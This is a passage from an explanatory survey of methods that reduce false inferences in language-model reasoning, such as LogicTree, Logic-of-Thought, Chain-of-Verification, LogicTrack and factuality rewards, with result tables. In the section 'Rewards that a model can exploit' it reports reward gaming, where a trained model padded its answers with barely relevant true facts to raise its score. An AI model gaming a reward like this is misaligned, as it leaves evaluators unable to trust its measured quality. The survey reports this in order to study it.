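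4. **Verification:** it compares the new fact with the claim in question, and the search stops if this settles the matter.

The model would start from "the pear is pithy" and derive that the pear is less dense than water. It would then match this to one condition of the rule about floating, retrieve "the pear is in water" for the other, and conclude that the pear floats. A simple word-matching program ranks which facts and rules to try first. It ranks rules higher if they share words with the claim, so the model would try a rule about floating before one about cooking.

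In LogicTree, only the verification step receives the claim, so the model has no opportunity to invent a premise that supports it. When He and Roy examined the method's failures on ProofWriter, they found no made-up premises.

The table shows their results with GPT-4o, averaged over five sets of puzzles. They read the proofs and counted an answer only if every step leading to it was valid. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method, explores several lines of reasoning but places fewer limits on each step.

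| Method | Correct proofs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.0% | 4.4 |
| Selection-Inference | 70.4% | 17.0 |
| LAMBADA | 81.6% | 21.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 83.1% | 15.7 |
| LogicTree | 95.6% | 20.3 |

(A step is one written inference for chain of thought and one call to the model for the other methods.)

Selection-Inference beat chain-of-thought prompting on the small model from 2022, but it doesn't with GPT-4o in these tests. LogicTree also outperformed the reasoning model o3-mini, used without a method that restricts inferences, by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

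He and Roy then replaced the word-matching order with a random one. On ProofWriter, the average number of steps doubled from 23.5 to 47.0, and the share of correct proofs fell from 97.0% to 91.7%. The method allowed the same inferences in both conditions, so the longer search must have caused the drop, which He and Roy attribute to the greater risk of error on longer paths. But the search also had a limit of 80 steps, so some of the additional failures may have been unfinished proofs rather than wrong ones.

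LogicTree took more steps than Tree of Thoughts, so fewer steps aren't always better. When He and Roy stopped LogicTree from reusing facts derived in other branches, its share of correct proofs on ProofWriter fell to 90.0%.

### Whether the direction matters

The studies disagree about which direction of reasoning is better. In a hand check of 100 ProofWriter puzzles, He and Roy found that LAMBADA selected relevant premises more often than Tree of Thoughts, which reasons forward, but made more inference mistakes. They suggest this is because training text usually runs from premises to conclusions. They also point out that a forward search that reaches a dead end still produces valid facts that other branches can use, while a failed backward search leaves nothing proved.

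Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, found that reasoning backward from a claim was more accurate than reasoning forward from the premises. In their method, HBLR, the model translates a sentence into formal logic only when it is confident in the translation, and leaves the other sentences as text. It then assumes that the claim is true, works back to the premises and checks its steps. Replacing the backward reasoning with a forward chain of thought, while keeping the check, lowered GPT-4's accuracy on all five sets of puzzles, by an average of 5.7 points. On ProofWriter, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 81.2%.

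Li and colleagues also estimated that the proof needed 82% of HBLR's reasoning on ProofWriter, compared with 59% for an earlier forward method.

These findings are compatible if using the question to guide the search matters most. LogicTree reasons forward but tries the rules closest to the claim first, whereas a plain chain of thought has no such ordering. Stronger models may also need less guidance. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a plain chain of thought solved 99.57% of the PrOntoQA puzzles, almost the same as HBLR's 99.72%.

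*Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes a model trained to choose between forward and backward reasoning depending on the problem. The paper reports higher accuracy and shorter responses on several mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME.

In *Prove What You Can* (2026), the model first sets out what it would have to show for the claim to be true and for it to be false. It then writes a list of inferences, each of which must cite stated premises or earlier inferences. A program rejects the list if a cited item doesn't exist or the citations run in a circle. After one chance to repair the list, the model failed this test in 2 of 4,085 runs. The test can't determine whether an inference follows from what it cites, which requires something like a logic solver.

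### Leaving the inference to fixed laws

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-of-Thought*, have a program make the new inferences instead of the model. The method has three phases:

1. **Extraction:** the model finds the "if-then" statements in the text and writes them as formulas. If G stands for "the pear is green", S for "it is sour" and C for "it is good for cooking", the puzzle contains G → S and S → C.
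2. **Extension:** a program applies three laws of logic. Double negation turns "not not p" into p. Contraposition turns p → q into "not q → not p". Transitivity combines p → q and q → r into p → r, which here gives G → C.
3. **Translation:** the model turns the new formulas back into sentences, such as "If the pear is green, it is good for cooking". These join the original text in the prompt, and the model then answers the question.

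The extension is sound, meaning it never derives a falsehood from true formulas, although it can derive facts that don't help, as in this example. Errors occur when the model extracts or translates. Suppose it leaves out the condition in the floating rule that the object is in water. The program would combine the faulty formula with the rule about pithy pears and conclude that every pithy pear floats, even one that isn't in water.

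Liu, Xu and colleagues counted the errors GPT-3.5 made on 135 puzzles from the FOLIO dataset. Extraction went wrong in 40% of the puzzles, translation in about 5% and extension in none. The method helped even when extraction went wrong. Their percentages imply that among the 54 puzzles with faulty extraction, it corrected 14 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. Among the other 81, it corrected 11 and made 7 wrong. The original text stays in the prompt, so the model can disregard a faulty addition. The numbers are small, but they also suggest that much of the gain doesn't depend on the new inferences being right.

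An experiment on RuleTaker, another set of puzzles, supports this. GPT-3.5 solved 51.9% of them when it answered directly and 59.4% with the full method. When the researchers skipped the extension and only translated the extracted formulas back into text, it solved 59.1%, so almost all of the gain came from restating the rules rather than from inferring anything new. On FOLIO, removing the contraposition law lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 72.2%, a difference of only about five puzzles.

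The method also adds little when a capable model already reasons step by step. For GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, the average gain across five sets of puzzles was about half a percentage point.

### Questions that don't supply the premises

All these methods work best when the text contains every premise. If the text contains only the question "Would a pear sink in water?", backward chaining can identify that it needs to know whether a pear is denser than water. But it finds no statement about this, so it answers "unknown", which avoids a hallucinated inference but leaves the question unanswered.

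If the program instead lets the model fill the gap from its parametric knowledge, restricting the other steps doesn't protect against a false density. Katz and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3 suggests that knowing what to look for isn't enough.

A strict method can fail when a premise is missing, even an obvious one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which Harry reads *Walden*, and a rule states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. LINC, which passes translated premises to a theorem prover, failed to reach the right conclusion because its translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Sun, Xu and colleagues report a similar failure in which the model did not infer that school roommates are of the same gender. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) argues that logic-based methods in general do well on highly structured puzzles but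 don't allow for ambiguity or for common knowledge that the text leaves out.

Restricting inferences also works well on the puzzles because they usually have only one route to the answer. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) examined 300 five-step ProofWriter puzzles and found that 94% of the steps in the smallest proof were necessary in every possible proof. Almost any other inference is therefore a distraction, and excluding it helps a great deal. Everyday questions, such as the one about Aristotle's laptop, often have several routes, and a method that allows only one may exclude the route whose premises are available.

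## Methods that check inferences or train models to make fewer false ones

A developer can let a model infer facts without restriction and then use a checker to remove the false ones. Training can also make the model write fewer false facts. Both approaches suit questions like the one about the pear, where the model has to supply premises from its own knowledge, but both can also leave out some true facts.

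### Checking with the same model

The simplest checker is the model that wrote the facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. **Draft:** the model answers the question.
2. **Plan:** it reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
3. **Check:** it answers those questions.
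4. **Revise:** it rewrites the draft to agree with the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, so the revised list left both out.

In the main tests, Llama 65B, a 2023 model, answered 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Chain-of-Verification raised the share of correct names to 36%.

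Much of this gain depended on hiding the draft during the third step. When the model wrote the checking questions and their answers in one pass, with the draft in its context, only 29% of the names were right. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to models repeating false statements that are already in their context. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions on a harder set of lists (22% of names were right, compared with 19%), apparently because the model tends to agree with the claim in a yes/no question.

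The method reduced the average number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3 and raised the share that were supported from 55.9% to 71.4%. These averages imply that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The lists of names lost proportionally more correct content, with right names falling from 0.59 to 0.38 per question as wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68.

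Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying an error from it, but a model that has learned the wrong density for a pear, such as 0.6, may give that figure in both the draft and the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can confirm wrong answers this way in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a system with web search did better than their method on very rare facts but worse on more common ones.

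Using a different model as the checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had several models judge Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to school arithmetic problems. In solutions with a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 49% of its own steps correctly, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. All the models tended to accept steps whether or not they were right, so a separate checker can miss an error it would not have made itself.

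### When a checker also removes true facts

The illustrative formula for P(k) can show when a checker does more harm by removing true facts than good by removing false ones. Suppose, as before, that each fact has a 30% chance of being useful and a 5% chance of being a harmful falsehood, and that the model guesses right half the time. In the lists, Chain-of-Verification removed about 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. A checker with those rates would lower the chance of a useful fact from 30% to 19.2% and the chance of a harmful falsehood from 5% to 1.15%.

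| Facts written | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the checker | 0.625 | 0.691 | 0.725 | 0.592 |
| Accuracy with the checker | 0.590 | 0.660 | 0.754 | 0.839 |

The checker lowers accuracy when the model has only one or two facts, because the model often has no other useful fact if the checker rejects one. With ten facts, another useful one usually remains, and removing false ones matters much more.

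The checker does more harm when useful facts are rare. If only 10% of facts are useful and 1% are harmful falsehoods, the checker lowers accuracy from 0.647 to 0.611 with four facts, and from 0.748 to 0.725 with ten.

For a single fact, the formula simplifies to P(1) = g + (1 − g)u − gv. A checker that removes a share s of falsehoods and a share r of useful facts therefore lowers accuracy whenever

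(1 − g)ur > gvs

The left side is the accuracy lost by removing useful facts, and the right side is the accuracy gained by removing false ones. If the rates stay at the original 30% and 5% but the model guesses right 90% of the time, the same checker raises accuracy with one fact from 0.885 to 0.909.

This calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to reject any useful fact. But it may reject obscure facts more often because there is less evidence for them, and answering a hard question may require those facts.

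### Looking facts up

A search tool can catch errors that the model would repeat when checking itself. VeriScore, for example, has a language model judge each claim in a text against Google Search results. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the time this takes from about two minutes per response to under five seconds by checking many claims at once. The language model can still misjudge a claim when it reads the evidence.

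Gekhman and colleagues' estimates for choosing clean traces suggest that removing false facts may add little accuracy by itself. A search can improve accuracy more if it also supplies facts that the model lacks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, combined both uses. The model first turns the question into a graph of triples (subject, relation, object), then adds triples from memory, up to three links away from the question. In each of up to five rounds, it picks a triple to correct or extend, and a program searches Wikipedia and Google for relevant passages. The model uses these passages to revise the graph and then answers from it.

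One question is which play the dances in Leonard Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances* were originally based on. The model links *Symphonic Dances* to *West Side Story* from memory. The search then finds that *West Side Story* was inspired by *Romeo and Juliet*, which is the answer.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-4-Scout on three sets of questions. Questions in ComplexWebQuestions and HotpotQA require several facts, while those in SimpleQA require a single, often obscure fact.

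| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.4% | 45.3% | 11.7% |
| Graph from memory | 68.1% | 48.3% | 14.1% |
| Graph corrected and extended by search | 68.7% | 54.8% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary text search | 61.5% | 48.3% | 16.6% |

The unverified triples alone raised scores by 2.4 to 3.7 points. Search added only 0.6 points on ComplexWebQuestions but 23 on SimpleQA, where it may often have found the final answer rather than corrected a premise. Wu and colleagues did not test correction and extension separately. The ordinary text search used only Wikipedia, so part of the graph's advantage over it may come from searching Google.

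A model could answer wrongly even when its graph contained the right fact. With search, Gemini-2.5-Flash's graphs contained 49.4% of the reference facts for SimpleQA, up from 22.6% without it, but the model's accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.5%. The other four models became more accurate with search.

Wu and colleagues also found that graphs were larger and answers less accurate on HotpotQA questions that needed more steps. They suggest that larger graphs make the right answer harder to pick out. But questions with more steps are also harder, which could explain the lower accuracy even if graph size had no effect.

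### Testing whether each step follows

A logic solver can detect wrong conclusions drawn from true premises. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one while the model was still reasoning, so that the model could replace a faulty step before building on it.

For each step, the model writes the premises it uses, any background knowledge it assumes, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas. The solver, Z3, then adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and the background knowledge. If the result is a contradiction, the conclusion must follow. For example, "this pear is less dense than water" and "anything less dense than water floats in it" contradict "this pear does not float in water", so the pear must float.

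GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the premises come from the question and whether the background knowledge is acceptable. The program combines both checks into a score. If the score is too low, the program sends the model a description of the fault and has it retry the step. If further attempts fail, the program keeps the highest-scoring attempt, so some faulty steps remain.

LogicTrack's prompt restricts the background knowledge to links in meaning, such as "a father is a parent". If the model still wrote a false density for the pear, the only safeguard would be GPT-4o-mini's judgement.

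Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 0.2 points (a Gemini 2.5 model) and 7.8 points (GPT-4o-mini). For GPT-4o-mini, the share of steps that the solver could not verify fell from 37% to 19%, and the share of problems answered correctly with only verified steps rose from 22% to 47%. Accuracy is the more independent measure, because LogicTrack selects steps that pass the solver's test and this selection accounts for part of the rise in verified steps.

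Accuracy fell in 18 of the 56 combinations of model and problem set. The largest drop was for Llama-3.1-8B on QASC, the school science questions that each need two facts. Its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.3%, even though its share of unverified steps fell from 45% to 16%. The percentages imply a test of only 73 questions, so the drop is just seven answers. Still, it shows that a model can write more valid steps and give fewer right answers.

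Hu and colleagues also tested the checks separately on a set of tax law problems. GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3% without LogicTrack, 71.0% with only the checks on premises and background knowledge, and 73.2% with only the solver's test of the conclusion. Using both also gave 73.2%. Most of the gain therefore did not require testing whether the conclusion followed. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model more attempts at a step, which the study did not test separately.

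They then trained three models on about 6,000 reasoning traces, many of which included a rejected step, a marker meaning "go back", and a corrected step. The trained models could correct themselves without the solver. In one example, a model inferred that something could not be cold because it was dull, which doesn't follow, and then went back to the relevant rule. In another, it dropped a valid but irrelevant conclusion that the solver's test alone would not have rejected.

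Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 55.1% to 68.1%, well above the 56.8% it reached with the solver. But the solver could not verify about 43% of its steps after training, compared with 42% before. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.1%, but the share of its steps that the solver could not verify also rose, from 38% to about 46%.

### Linking each step to its premises

A checker that finds a false step still has to work out which later steps depend on it. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by having a model list the earlier steps that each step directly depends on. A checker then looks for errors in each step's arithmetic and, seeing only those premises, tests whether the step follows from them. Finally, a program marks every otherwise valid step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error".

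If a chain of inferences includes the false claim that a pear is denser than water, the links between inferences show that the conclusion that the pear sinks must also be removed. A calculation of the pear's price can stay because it doesn't depend on that claim.

On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-70B found 97.6% of the premises and GPT-4o found 94.4%. The table shows how well models then labelled steps in solutions with wrong answers.

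| Checker and what it reads | Correct steps accepted | New errors caught | Inherited errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The checkers improved most at catching inherited errors, partly because a program now finds them by following the links. They also rejected more correct steps, especially in harder mathematics. In correct solutions to competition problems, the share of steps that Llama-3.1-70B labelled correctly fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. A system that deleted every rejected step would lose a lot of valid work.

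Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether removing the rejected steps improved the answers. They found that every model judged solutions more accurately when GPT-4o had planted the error than when the error had occurred naturally. Given only the premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in those with natural errors. Phan and colleagues found a similar difference when models corrected errors in their own traces, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how well checking and self-correction work.

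The method also can't check a premise the model recalls, such as a pear's density, because the premise doesn't follow from any earlier step.

### Rewarding supported statements in training

Checking every answer takes time. A developer can instead use a checker during training, so the model learns to write fewer false statements and needs no checker afterwards.

Ordinary training for reasoning can have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models without this training, using six sets of requests for long factual answers. On average, 55.0% of the facts in DeepSeek-V3's answers were supported, compared with 44.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The share was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B wrote more supported facts than Qwen2.5-32B, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

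One likely reason is that this training usually rewards only the final answer, so models can also learn false facts from successful traces, as Atmakuru and Goyal found. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also scored the reasoning, checking each sentence against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scored 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Li and Ng added the average score to the reward for a right answer.

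Their method also changes the credit for individual sentences. Training makes a contradicted sentence less likely even if the attempt containing it does better than the others, and makes a supported sentence more likely even if its attempt does worse. This could counter the problem that Atmakuru and Goyal found.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. On HaluEval-QA, where the model must choose the correct answer from two, its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%.

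These gains combine the effects of checking sentences and ordinary training on the same questions. Li and Ng also trained a model with rewards only for right answers. Its responses were about as long, but its reasoning had less factual support, and it did worse on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. This comparison is better evidence that checking sentences helped, and it suggests that the model trained with those checks did not become more factual just by writing less.

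However, HaluEval-QA may not be a good measure of hallucination. One of the other models scored 11.6% on it, although guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so the scores may partly reflect whether a model follows the required format. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA also stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual training questions.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Chen and colleagues used a reward for long answers, where a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on the one of ten sample answers with the highest share of supported facts. This raised the share from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported facts per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

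They then trained the model further with a reward that has up to three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds support for. B is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

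The table shows the results for different combinations. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | Share of facts supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
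| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for accuracy and detail had the highest share of supported facts but the least popular answers. It had learned to add true statements that were barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance largely prevented this, and the resulting model still wrote 23% more supported facts than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones.

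Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, though with different underlying models, and no human checked the results. The training may therefore have taught the model some habits that raise its VeriScore results without making its answers more accurate. The reward also applied only to the final answer, so the study doesn't show whether the facts in the reasoning trace became more accurate.

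### Rewarding facts that lead to the right answer

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to write facts that help another model answer. Their method, VAKE, gives the first model a question and up to ten triples from related documents, excluding any that contain the answer. The model adds triples of its own, and a second model, whose weights don't change, answers from the combined list. The first model gets a reward when that answer is right. In a second stage, it learns to reason and answer the question itself.

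On three sets of questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.4% without this training. After the first stage, it reached 31.3% when the unchanged model was given the added triples. After both stages, it reached 33.2% when it wrote triples before answering and 33.1% when it reasoned without them. Ordinary training that rewarded right answers gave at most 28.0%.

On four sets of questions that it had not trained on, the trained model averaged 38.9% when it only reasoned and 35.5% when it also added triples. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 41.4% and 38.4%. Training a model to write useful facts may therefore improve its recall even if it doesn't later write them as triples. But RECITE, which prompts an untrained model to recall relevant text before answering, scored 38.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, almost as high as VAKE.

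In VAKE, a false triple, such as one giving a pear's density as 0.6, earns the same reward as a true one if it leads to the right answer. The model could also write its answer into a triple, so the added facts may not be intermediate steps.

Ying and colleagues had GPT-4o judge where the added triples came from, and it attributed 80–96% of them to the model's own knowledge. But this category includes every triple that cannot be derived from the supplied facts, so it would also include hallucinated ones. In another test, they selected true triples that could not be derived from the supplied facts, hid the final part of each, and asked models to fill it in. The trained 7-billion-parameter model was right 35.2% of the time, while untrained models with up to 72 billion parameters were right less than 27% of the time. However, the trained model had an advantage because it had written those triples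 itself. A fairer test would use facts that none of the models had written.
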